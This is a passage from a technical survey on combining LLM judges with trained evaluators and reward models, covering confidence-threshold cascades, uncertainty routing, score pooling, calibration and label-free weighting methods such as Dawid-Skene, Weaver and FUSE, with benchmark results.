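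|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| Only the first judge right | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Only the fallback right | 12 | 100 | 112 |
| Both wrong | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The first judge alone is right on 840 items and the fallback alone on 912. The cascade is right on 920, of which 670 were kept by the first judge and 250 were passed to the fallback. That is 8 more than the fallback alone (20 − 12) and 80 more than the first judge alone (100 − 20).

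The cascade beats the fallback here although the first judge is seven points less accurate overall. The first judge only needs to be slightly more accurate than the fallback on the items it keeps. If the two are equally accurate on those items, the cascade matches the fallback and saves the fee on 70% of the calls. The cascade still gets 12 of the kept items wrong that the fallback would have gotten right. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), which applies a similar rule to a reward model with a quick mode and a reasoning mode, calls such an item a missed escalation.

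The 48 shared errors don't affect either comparison, but they limit any rule for choosing between the two verdicts to 952 correct items. On JudgeBench, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that Jev got wrong with the replies in one order, while Jev was right on 9 of GPT-6's 24 errors. A perfect rule would therefore score 95.7%, compared with 93.1% for GPT-6 alone. When only one of the two was right, it was usually GPT-6, so a cascade on those pairs has little chance of beating GPT-6 and can easily do worse.

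### Passing on what the training data did not cover

A reward model can be uncertain because the question is a close call on which people disagree, or because the question is unlike anything in its training data. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a cascade should pass on items only for the second reason. A judge with broader knowledge may well pick the better reply when the reward model's training data lacked similar replies, but even a stronger judge can't give a better answer when people are divided.

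They built a reward model that measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately. It starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads a prompt with two replies, and returns a score for how strongly people would prefer one over the other. The training set was small, with 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, a collection of human comparisons. A score near zero means that the pair is a close call. For the other kind of uncertainty, the researchers used a method called SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process), which turns each pair into a vector of features, φ. After training, one more pass through the data produces a matrix, Σ, that records which combinations of features the training pairs covered poorly. The uncertainty of a new pair is

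u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ),

where λ is a constant. It is close to 1 for pairs that resemble the training data and grows as they become less familiar. The model also divides its preference score by u, which moves the score for unfamiliar pairs towards zero. As intended, u was higher on average on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on HelpSteer2. The extra machinery cost less than one point of accuracy.

The method needs a model that compares replies in pairs. An ordinary reward model scores each reply separately, but human comparisons determine only the differences between scores. For example, adding 5 to every score for one prompt doesn't change which replies are preferred. Two equally good reward models can therefore give the same reply very different scores, so the spread between their scores is a poor measure of their uncertainty.

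Xu and colleagues sent pairs with u above a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with no special training as a judge. They gave it six criteria, including helpfulness and correctness, and it either picked the better reply or answered that it couldn't tell the two apart. For comparison, they also sent it the same number of random pairs.

| RewardBench: share sent | By uncertainty | At random | RM-Bench: share sent | By uncertainty | At random |
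|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Selecting pairs by uncertainty worked better than selecting them at random at every level. With 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs sent on, the cascade closed 86% of the gap between the reward model and DeepSeek-R1. On RM-Bench, sending a similar share closed 69%. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on unfamiliar pairs, so equal numbers of calls don't mean equal running time, but selecting by uncertainty was still better when compared by time. On RewardBench, the cascade reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random selection needed 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

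The cascade has weak spots that the averages don't show. On RewardBench's safety pairs, choosing which pairs to send to the judge at random worked slightly better than choosing by uncertainty at the two highest call rates (91.6% against 90.0% at the highest). On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the reward model alone scored 44.9%, worse than guessing. The cascade raised this to 65.3%, still well short of DeepSeek-R1's 78.9%. Evidently, the uncertainty measure did not flag many of the pairs the reward model got wrong as unfamiliar.

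The argument for ignoring close calls is plausible, but these experiments don't test it. They compare u only with random selection, so they can't show whether it does better than simply sending the large judge the pairs with scores near zero. Jev's confidence, which works well in the cascades below, doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

#### Training a model on the cascade's verdicts

Xu and colleagues then used the cascade for its intended purpose, supplying the reward for training a chat model. The chat model, also based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote four replies to each of 19,456 prompts. The cascade compared the replies with one another, and training made the preferred ones more likely. A verdict from DeepSeek-R1 counted as a fixed difference of 2 in favour of the better reply, or 0 for a tie.

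| Reward signal | Share of pairs sent | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Reward model alone | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| By uncertainty | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| By uncertainty | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| By uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| At random | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
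| At random | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
| At random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

All three tests use GPT-4-class models to grade open-ended replies. Models trained with uncertainty routing did better than those trained with random routing in every comparison except one on MT-Bench. But the effects are small. The best Arena-Hard result is 1.7 points above the reward model alone, and the confidence interval around each win rate extends about two points either way. Random routing at the lowest rate scored below the reward model alone, although it used a better judge for part of the signal, which suggests how much these results vary by chance. Uncertainty routing's benefit to judging accuracy is much better established than its benefit to the trained model.

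### Jev with GPT-6 as the fallback

Li and colleagues tested the one-sided rule on judges that are much closer in accuracy. They fixed the rule and the list of candidate thresholds in advance, then chose the lowest threshold at which the cascade scored no more than two points below GPT-6 on 96 labelled pairs, which was 0.90. They applied this threshold unchanged to 1,610 other pairs, with Jev grading each pair in both orders and GPT-6 in one.

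| Held-out pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Cascade minus GPT-6 (95% interval) | Passed on | Fee relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | +1.3 (+0.5 to +2.0) | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | −0.7 (−2.2 to +0.7) | 65% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | +0.9 (+0.2 to +1.7) | 31% | 41% |

The pairs passed to GPT-6 contained 85% of Jev's errors. Overall, the cascade was more accurate than GPT-6 alone at less than half the fee, but RewardBench supplied 83% of the pairs and all of the gain in accuracy. On the RewardBench pairs that Jev kept, it got 17 more right than GPT-6 did. On the JudgeBench pairs it kept, it got two fewer right. That loss is too small to distinguish from chance, but the cascade also saved much less money on JudgeBench.

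The headline figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. An earlier version of the study had only 510 held-out pairs, 53% of them from JudgeBench. On those pairs, the same policy, with the same judges and threshold, scored 92.5% and cost 57% as much as GPT-6, which scored 93.1%.

Comparing the cascade with GPT-6 also exaggerates its benefit, because GPT-6 is the most expensive judge in the study but not the most accurate on these pairs. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 93.0% alone, so the cascade's lead over the best single LLM judge is only 0.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 41% as much as GPT-6 on the study's timing sample, and the cascade cost about the same fraction on the held-out pairs. Fees vary with the length of the items, so this comparison is rough, but a team could have had nearly the same result for nearly the same money by using a cheaper large judge without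 a cascade. The stronger case for a cascade is that it also reduces the cost of using the cheaper judge. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the fallback, the cascade matched that model's 93.0% at 42% of its fee.

#### Changing the fallback

Li and colleagues chose a threshold the same way for each of twelve possible fallbacks. With GPT-5.4, the threshold was again 0.90, and the cascade gained 0.4 points on RewardBench and matched GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench. With five weaker fallbacks, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B, the procedure set the threshold at 0.50, so the cascade used Jev's verdict in every case. This was the right choice because Jev was more accurate than any of the five.

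The procedure failed with GPT-5.6. The threshold set from the 96 labelled pairs was 0.70, and Jev decided 71.5% of the JudgeBench pairs without passing them on. The cascade scored 4.8 points below GPT-5.6 on that benchmark (95% interval 1.5 to 8.5), or 13 of the 270 pairs, and 0.8 points above it on RewardBench. Across both benchmarks it trailed by only 0.1 points at 21% of GPT-5.6's fee, so anyone who saw only the combined figure would think the cascade had done very well. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench, too few to reveal the problem.

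#### Changing the threshold

The researchers also tried other thresholds on all 1,850 preference pairs and the 3,000 HaluEval answers, with GPT-6 as the fallback. Each cell in the table gives the share of items passed to GPT-6, then the cascade's accuracy minus GPT-6's in percentage points. Picking the best row for each benchmark would mean choosing the threshold using the test labels, so the table shows how the rule behaves but doesn't forecast its accuracy.

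| Threshold | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 15%, +1.7 | 45%, −4.3 | 11%, −0.3 |
| 0.90 | 25%, +1.3 | 65%, −0.9 | 17%, −0.2 |
| 0.95 | 33%, +1.1 | 77%, −0.9 | 22%, −0.1 |
| 0.99 | 53%, +0.5 | 90%, 0.0 | 31%, 0.0 |

A stricter threshold raises accuracy on JudgeBench, but on RewardBench it wastes money and lowers accuracy once GPT-6 is judging more than the least certain 15% of pairs. Jev alone was 0.4 points more accurate than GPT-6 on RewardBench, and the cascade's lead over GPT-6 was 1.7 points when GPT-6 judged that 15%. Sending more pairs to GPT-6 replaced more correct verdicts than wrong ones. Jev was right on 60 RewardBench pairs that GPT-6 got wrong, and GPT-6 was right on 54 that Jev got wrong. At a threshold of 0.90, the cascade gave each judge most of the pairs it was better at. Jev was right on 19 more of the pairs it kept than GPT-6 was, and GPT-6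 was right on 13 more of the rest than Jev was.

The right threshold also depends on the number of permitted answers. When Jev had to pick the best of four replies, a threshold of 0.90 sent 71 of 100 prompts to the large judge and gave 74% accuracy. A threshold of 0.50 sent only 20 and matched GPT-6's accuracy of 75%. Probabilities are usually lower when spread over four options than over two, so a threshold that suits pairs can be much too strict for longer lists.

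Over all 4,850 items, the cascade with a threshold of 0.90 scored 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6 alone and 89.0% for a policy that spent the same amount on randomly chosen items. The cascade made 1,106 calls to GPT-6. On those items GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and Jev 67.7%, so the calls removed a net total of about 81 errors for about $12, or 15 cents per error. A team can compare that figure with what a wrong verdict costs it. The assumption that GPT-6 is equally reliable on all items is false here, since it was right on 94.4% of the items left to Jev but only 75.0% of those passed on. A threshold calculated from its average accuracy would therefore pass on too many items.

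### Other first judges

A cascade needs a first judge that is confident often enough to save money and is rarely wrong when it is confident. Li and colleagues tested seven other models in place of Jev, with GPT-6 as the fallback and the same procedure for setting the threshold. Skywork and PairRM are reward models, and the other five are cheap or open LLMs. Skywork returns no probabilities, so they used the gap between its scores for the two replies as its confidence.

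| First judge | RewardBench: kept | Minus GPT-6 | Fee | JudgeBench: kept | Minus GPT-6 | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 75% | +1.3 | 27% | 35% | −0.7 | 67% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 76% | +2.8 | 22% | 34% | −6.7 | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88% | +1.2 | 16% | 63% | −7.4 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | +0.5 | 14% | 80% | −4.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 55% | +0.3 | 45% | 20% | −0.4 | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | −0.1 | 62% | 8% | −0.7 | 98% |
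| Qwen3 32B | 23% | +0.2 | 79% | 4% | −0.4 | 96% |
| PairRM | 0% | 0.0 | 100% | 0% | 0.0 | 100% |

Fees are relative to GPT-6 alone and exclude hardware for models the researchers ran themselves. Jev was the only first judge that stayed within two points of GPT-6 on both benchmarks and saved at least 30% of the GPT-6 fee on each. Skywork kept almost the same share of the JudgeBench pairs as Jev, but its cascade lost a net 18 pairs there, compared with two for Jev's. A large gap between Skywork's scores was evidently an unreliable sign that the preferred answer was correct. However, Skywork's cascade was the most accurate of all on RewardBench, so it may be the better choice for a team that grades only ordinary chat.

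The researchers ran this comparison after they knew Jev's results, and each threshold is based on the same 96 pairs. The heavy losses on JudgeBench are partly due to thresholds that were too low, such as 0.60 for Gemini 3 Flash. Higher thresholds would have reduced both the losses and the savings.

Two other studies support the general pattern. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) used Anthropic's Opus as the fallback and also fixed its thresholds before the evaluation. On LLMBar, where Opus alone scored 91.7%, a newer version of Jev passed 10% of the items to Opus, and the cascade scored 90.7% at 15% of Opus's cost. Perplexity's Decider passed on 17%, and its cascade matched Opus's score at 21% of the cost. JudgeBench was again harder. Opus scored 94.4%, compared with 92.3% for the Jev cascade, which passed on 60% of the items, and 91.5% for the Decider cascade, which passed on 41%. With a weaker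 decision model, Kev-4B, the cascade had to pass on 80% of the LLMBar items to come within a point of Opus, and on JudgeBench it remained five points behind after passing on 67%. Kev-4B's choice of items to pass on still gave scores 1.5 to 5 points higher than random selection.

A first judge can be too inaccurate to settle more than a few items itself. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested an open decision model whose accuracy on some benchmarks was close to guessing. To meet the study's accuracy requirement for the items it kept, the cascade had to pass 92% to 100% of items to the large judge. It did little harm, because the model's confidence was appropriately low. Roitman suggests measuring the first judge's accuracy before building a cascade, and not building one if that accuracy is below 60%. This threshold is a rule of thumb that makes most sense for questions with two possible answers.

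Saving money is the more dependable of a cascade's two benefits. Even in rubric grading, where the judges share most of their confident errors, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a cascade could match the best LLM judge on seven sets of items for 6% to 47% of the judge's cost.

### Running the cascade live

Li and colleagues calculated the results above from verdicts they had already collected, which can't show how long a cascade takes. They therefore ran the policy live on 510 of the held-out pairs, 270 from JudgeBench and 240 from RewardBench. Jev graded both orders of each pair at the same time, and the cascade called GPT-6 only if the averaged confidence was below 0.90. The decision whether to send a pair to GPT-6 matched the earlier calculation 98.6% of the time. The cascade was 92.5% accurate, against 93.1% for GPT-6 alone, at 57% of GPT-6's fee. Because they had already analysed these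 pairs, the run confirms that the calculation was sound but adds no evidence about new tasks.

The median time per pair fell from 2.10 seconds with GPT-6 alone to 0.27 seconds with the cascade. This overstates the overall speedup, because Jev judged slightly more than half the pairs alone, so the median pair was a fast one. Those pairs took 0.18 seconds, while pairs passed to GPT-6 took 2.50 seconds, longer than with GPT-6 alone, because both judges ran in turn. The slowest 5% of pairs took at least 4.26 seconds, compared with 4.49 for GPT-6 alone. On JudgeBench, where most pairs went to GPT-6, the median improved by only 0.14 seconds. A cascade therefore suits a team that grades large batches better than one that must guarantee a quick answer on every item.

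## Averaging or weighting the scores of both judges

A cascade discards the trained evaluator's score when it passes an item to the large-model judge, whereas averaging uses both judges' scores on every item. Part of each judge's error is noise, and some of it cancels in the average because one judge may score an item too high when the other scores it too low.

Averaging saves no money, because the LLM judge has to grade everything. A team that already pays for an LLM judge can add a trained evaluator almost for free, but this makes sense only if the combined score is more accurate than the LLM judge's score alone.

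### When a plain average beats the better judge

Suppose each judge's score equals the item's true quality plus an error that is zero on average. Let s₁ be the standard deviation of the better judge's errors and s₂ that of the worse judge's. Let r be the correlation between the two sets of errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together. The error of the plain average is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is

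(s₁² + s₂² + 2·r·s₁·s₂) / 4.

The better judge alone has a variance of s₁². The average therefore beats it only when

s₂² + 2·r·s₁·s₂ < 3·s₁².

Averaging two equally noisy judges reduces the error variance whenever their errors have a correlation below 1. If the errors are uncorrelated, the worse judge's standard deviation can be up to 1.73 times the better judge's before the average becomes noisier than the better judge alone. Positive correlation lowers that limit. With standard deviations s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1.5, the average helps only if the correlation r is below 0.25. At r = 0.2 its variance is 0.96, slightly better than the better judge's 1, but at r = 0.6 it is 1.26, which is worse than using the better judge alone.

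A weighted average can do better. The weight on the better judge that minimises the variance is

w₁ = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂),

and the other judge gets 1 − w₁. The table continues the example. The better judge alone has a variance of 1 in every row.

| Correlation of errors | Variance of plain average | Best weight on better judge | Variance with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
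| 0 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 1.26 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

With the right weights, the combination is never worse than the better judge, but at a correlation of r = 0.6 its variance is less than 1% lower. At r = 0.67 (s₁ divided by s₂), the best weight on the worse judge reaches zero. A team has to estimate the spreads and the correlation from labelled items, and an error in those estimates can easily raise the variance by more than 1%.

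Combining two judges' outputs can improve on the better judge only if they give graded scores, which show how strongly each one leans, rather than bare verdicts. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) recounts Nitzan and Paroush's classical result that the best weight for an independent voter is the log-odds of its accuracy, ln(p/(1 − p)). A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 80% of the time gets 1.39. The first judge therefore wins every disagreement, so a weighted vote between their verdicts gives the same result as using the better judge alone.

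Rozza and colleagues combined nine small language models on 1,560 questions, though the models were answering questions instead of judging answers. Replacing each model's single answer with its distribution over answers raised the accuracy of an unweighted vote by 8.4 percentage points. Weighting the models by reliability added another 5.5 points.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Averaging also assumes that the judges use the same scale, which they rarely do. For example, most of Jev's scores on RewardBench lie near 0 or 1, while an LLM judge's grades take only a few distinct values. Suppose the trained evaluator gives reply A 0.98 and reply B 0.02, and the LLM judge gives them 6 and 8 out of 10, which convert to 0.6 and 0.8. The LLM judge prefers B, but A has the higher average, 0.79 to 0.41. The evaluator's two scores are 0.96 apart and the LLM judge's only 0.2, so the evaluator decides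 the outcome even though the weights are equal.

Another way to average reply B's scores is to convert them to log-odds first. The score of 0.02 becomes −3.89 and the score of 0.8 becomes 1.39. Their mean is −1.25, which converts back to a probability of 0.22, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary average. Statisticians call the ordinary average a linear pool and the average of log-odds a logarithmic pool. The logarithmic pool gives even more influence to the judge with the more extreme score.

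With two judges, equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, the linear and logarithmic pools always produce the same verdict, because each gives a "yes" exactly when the two probabilities add up to more than 1. The pools can differ at other thresholds and in how they rank items. At a threshold of 0.30, reply B gets a "yes" from the linear pool and a "no" from the logarithmic one. The linear pool also ranks B above a reply to which both judges give 0.30, while the logarithmic pool ranks B below it.

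When one judge is nearly certain, its score can dominate the logarithmic pool. If the evaluator gave reply B 0.0001 instead of 0.02, the linear average would barely change, from 0.41 to 0.40, but the logarithmic one would fall from 0.22 to 0.02. One judge's overconfident mistake can therefore outweigh the other judge's correct score. Developers usually guard against this by limiting how close to 0 or 1 a score can go.

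Neither pool is always right. If both judges are well calibrated and rely on independent evidence, and positives and negatives are equally common, adding their log-odds gives the correct probability, which is 0.08 for reply B. If both judges rely on the same evidence, adding the log-odds counts that evidence twice. Averaging the log-odds is a cautious compromise between these cases.

#### Normalisation

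The simplest way to make the scores comparable is to rescale them. In *Fusion-Eval*, Shu, Wichers and colleagues converted an LLM judge's 1-to-5 grades to the 0-to-1 range of their trained evaluators before averaging. This gives the scores the same limits, but one judge may still use only the middle of the range while the other uses the ends. Subtracting each judge's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation addresses this by giving both judges' scores the same spread.

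Reward model scores need rescaling before they are combined with another judge's, because training on rankings doesn't fix their scale. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, contrast reward models with models trained to predict a target value, whose scores do have a meaningful scale. Even when two judges both score from 0 to 1, a 0.8 from one may not mean the same as a 0.8 from the other.

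#### Calibration before fusing

Calibration solves that problem directly. The developer uses labelled items to measure how often replies with each score are positive, then replaces the score with that frequency. Suppose 15% of the replies that the evaluator scores at about 0.02 are positive. The calibrated score is then 0.15, and the logarithmic average for reply B rises from 0.22 to 0.46. The evaluator still lowers the average, but only as much as its results on the labelled items justify.

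Calibrating each judge doesn't make the average calibrated. If two independent, calibrated judges both give an item 0.8 and half of all items are positive, the true probability is 0.94, but the average, weighted or not, is still 0.8. A team that needs the combined score to be a probability has to calibrate again after combining the scores.

### Learning the weights from labelled items

Logistic regression can set the scale and the weights in one step. With x₁ and x₂ as the two judges' log-odds, it fits three numbers, a, b₁ and b₂, so that

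log-odds of "yes" = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

matches the labels as closely as possible. Setting a to 0 and both weights to 0.5 gives the logarithmic average, and setting both weights to 1 gives the sum for independent evidence. The fit chooses between these and everything else. It shrinks the weight of an overconfident judge, and if the weaker judge mostly repeats what the stronger one has already contributed, its weight falls towards zero.

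*Stacking* means training one model on the outputs of others. David Wolpert described it in 1992, and it became a standard way of combining classifiers. The labelled items used to fit the regression must be new to the trained evaluator. If the evaluator learned from them, its scores will look more reliable than they are, and the regression will give them too much weight.

Learned weights aren't always worth the effort. Rozza and colleagues note that equal weights are often competitive with fitted ones in the older literature on pooling opinions. Fixed formulas can also work. *Multi-Layered Evaluation Using a Fusion of Metrics and LLMs as Judges* (Rahnamoun and Shamsfard, 2025) combines word-matching and similarity metrics with LLM judges to grade answers to open-domain questions, and its formula outperformed earlier evaluation methods.

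The benefit of weighting depends largely on how much the judges differ in accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 open reward models and LLM judges, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to pick a correct answer from 100 that Llama 3.3 70B had written to the same question. The judges' individual success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. Weights fitted to the correct labels of all the test answers beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points, which is an upper limit because nobody has those labels in practice. Fitting the weights to 1% of the labels lowered accuracy by 20.1% on average. A pair of judges should need fewer labels than a pool of 33 because it has far fewer weights to fit.

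### Estimating the weights from agreement

Labels are expensive, but verdicts on unlabelled items also contain information about the judges' accuracy. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several raters without knowing any correct answers. It starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority verdict. It then estimates each rater's error rates as if the guesses were right, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

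A small example shows why this can work. Suppose three judges give yes/no verdicts, each is equally accurate on positives and negatives, and their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Two judges with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate A therefore satisfies

2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If the first and second judges agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If p is the first judge's accuracy, (2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so p is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third. The square root could also be negative, so the method must assume that most of the judges are better than chance.

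With only two judges, the agreement rate gives one equation for two unknown accuracies. An agreement rate of 74% is consistent with the trained evaluator being 90% accurate and the LLM judge 80%, or the reverse. A team therefore can't learn from agreement alone which of them to trust. It needs labels or at least one more judge.

The independence assumption is the method's main weakness. Suppose the first two judges have the same accuracies as before but are both wrong on 7% of the items instead of the 2% that independence implies. They now agree on 84% of items, and their estimated accuracies rise to 98% and 86%, while the third judge's drops to 67%. Because shared errors raise the estimates, the method gives the most weight to the judges that make the same mistakes.

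#### Weaver

Saad-Falcon and colleagues adapted this idea to their pool of 33 judges in a system called Weaver. It converts every score to a yes/no vote, drops judges that appear uninformative, and estimates the share of correct answers from labels for 1% of the data. It then searches for the true positive and true negative rates for each judge that best reproduce how often each pair of judges agrees. Using these rates, and treating the judges as independent, it combines the votes into a probability that the answer is correct. Because each judge has two rates, its "yes" and its "no" can carry different weights.

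Converting scores to votes discards the information that made averaging attractive. The researchers compared several ways of converting them by fitting logistic regressions to the results. Raw scores did well when there were many labels, but votes were about as good and more robust when there were few. On a test with few correct answers, counting only the top 15% of each judge's scores as a "yes" worked well.

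Weaver's selections were right 87.7% of the time on average across four benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for the first answer Llama wrote and 72.2% for the answer it gave most often. Running 33 judges on every answer takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained a classifier with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. The classifier kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a small fraction of the computation. A team can therefore use a large pool of judges to train a single evaluator, then run only that evaluator.

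#### FUSE

Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) used no labels in *FUSE*. They first confirmed that the judges' scores in Weaver's data are not independent, since they are clearly correlated even among only the correct answers or only the wrong ones. An existing method that assumes independence did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings.

Their own method requires less independence. It chooses the cut-offs that make the judges' votes look as independent as possible in groups of three, which it can check without labels. It then uses those votes to estimate each judge's error rates and the probability that each answer is correct. These probabilities replace labels in training a logistic regression on the original scores. The method can do this separately for each question, so a judge that is good at algebra but poor at law can have a different weight on each.

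The researchers reran Weaver's published code and compared it with their method and several others. Each figure is the share of questions on which the method selected a correct answer. Logistic regression and Weaver had labels for 5% of the questions. The best single judge is the one with the highest accuracy against the correct labels, averaged over right and wrong answers.

| Test | Random pick | Best single judge | Plain average | Logistic regression | Weaver | FUSE |
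|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 42.9% | 59.1% | 60.1% | 69.3% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.3% | 50.8% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 64.1% | 64.4% |
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 87.2% | 92.4% | 96.2% | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| MMLU | 82.6% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 91.8% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 53.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% |
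| IMO Shortlist | 53.3% | 59.7% | 63.8% | 60.2% | 62.1% | 63.8% |

The first five rows use Weaver's mixed pool of reward models and LLM judges and are good evidence for combining the two kinds. The plain average beat the best single judge on all five tests, and FUSE beat the plain average by 0.4 to 6.8 points. When the answers came from the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the pool contained only reward models, and the plain average fell below the best single judge on four of the five tests. The lack of LLM judges may explain this, but the answers were also different and the pool was smaller.

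Almost all the judges in the last two rows are prompted LLMs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the plain average did slightly worse than picking an answer at random. However, all the methods scored within about three points of each other on 649 questions, so their order is uncertain. On the IMO Shortlist, a set of olympiad maths problems, the plain average tied for first place. The nine judges who graded those answers had similar accuracy and only weakly correlated errors, conditions under which the variance formula favours equal weights.

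Learned weights also depend on the labels matching the task. In another test, Lee and colleagues mixed 100 questions from each of the first five benchmarks and took all the labels from GPQA. On the 8B model's answers, Weaver scored 58.4%, compared with 64.2% for the plain average and 65.2% for FUSE. A plain average doesn't use labels, so it can't adapt to good ones or be harmed by misleading ones.

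Rozza and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about labels using a simplified Dawid-Skene model with one reliability figure for each language model. Their combination answered 76.9% of questions correctly, 2.0 percentage points more than the best single model, and fitting the weights to labels gave no significant improvement. With several judges, a team can therefore often set the weights from the judges' agreement instead of from labels, but it still needs labels to measure the result's accuracy.

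### Weights that change from item to item

A fixed weight treats a judge as equally reliable on every item. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to set new weights for each item. Its judges were six LLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which graded summaries, dialogue, reasoning, translations and general helpfulness. The network receives each judge's probability for every grade on the scale, rather than a single grade. Two judges may both choose a 4, but one may put nearly all its probability on that grade while the other spreads it across 3, 4 and 5. The network uses these probabilities to weight the judges. The method then merges their distributions in a logarithmic pool and takes the expected grade as the final score.

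The researchers measured success by rank correlation with human scores, averaged over ten combinations of data set and grading scale.

| Method | Mean correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.304 |
| Logarithmic pool, fixed weights | 0.341 |
| Best single judge in each case | 0.341 |
| Logarithmic pool, weights set for each item | 0.383 |

Weighting the judges equally was clearly worse than using the best judge alone. The fixed weights were calculated from the size and correlation of the judges' errors on labelled items, much like the two-judge weights above, and only matched the best judge. Setting weights for each item clearly beat equal weights, but its lead over the best judge was inconclusive on these ten cases (interval −0.007 to +0.088). After adding six more cases, the researchers found that per-item weights beat the best judge by 0.039 on average,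 with improvements in 12 of the 16 cases (p = 0.018, two-sided). Some cases share the same examples graded on different scales, so the evidence is weaker than 16 independent tests would provide.

The method needs human scores for training. The main pool had no trained evaluator, but one that returns a probability for each grade, as Jev does for score questions, could be added without changing the method.

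### Letting an LLM merge the scores

A developer can also put the trained evaluators' scores in the LLM judge's prompt and let the judge weight them. Shu and colleagues did this with PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in a 2024 workshop paper. Their prompt contained the text to grade, along with a description of each trained evaluator and the score it gave. One version also included a plan, which an LLM had written in advance, listing the evaluators relevant to each criterion. For factual consistency, for example, the plan listed a model that checks whether a summary follows from its source.

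The table shows how well overall scores correlate with human ratings on SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, and TopicalChat, a benchmark of dialogue replies. For TopicalChat, one of the added scores was the probability that PaLM 2 would generate the reply.

| Method | SummEval | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 alone | 0.879 | 0.660 |
| Plain average with the other scores | 0.895 | 0.737 |
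| Average weighted by correlation with humans | 0.895 | 0.742 |
| PaLM 2 merges the scores, no plan | 0.895 | 0.735 |
| PaLM 2 merges the scores, with plan | 0.962 | 0.764 |

PaLM 2 did better than every average when it had a plan, but no better than simple arithmetic without one. GPT-4 was a stronger judge to begin with, scoring 0.912 on SummEval. Averaging its scores with the other evaluators' left that figure unchanged, while letting it use a plan to merge them raised it to 0.946. These SummEval figures measure how well each method ranks only 16 whole summarisation systems, so GPT-4's improvement amounts to ordering about two more of the 120 pairs correctly.

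Averaging the trained evaluators alone shows errors cancelling more clearly. On SummEval, none of the three had a correlation with human ratings above 0.695, but their plain average reached 0.828. The evaluators took about an eighth of a second per summary, while PaLM 2 took seven seconds to merge the scores.

An LLM that has read the evaluator's score no longer gives an independent verdict. If the evaluator is confidently wrong, the LLM may follow it, and the developer can't tell from the result whether the two would have disagreed. Getting an independent verdict as well requires a second call to the LLM without the score.

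### When pooling makes things worse

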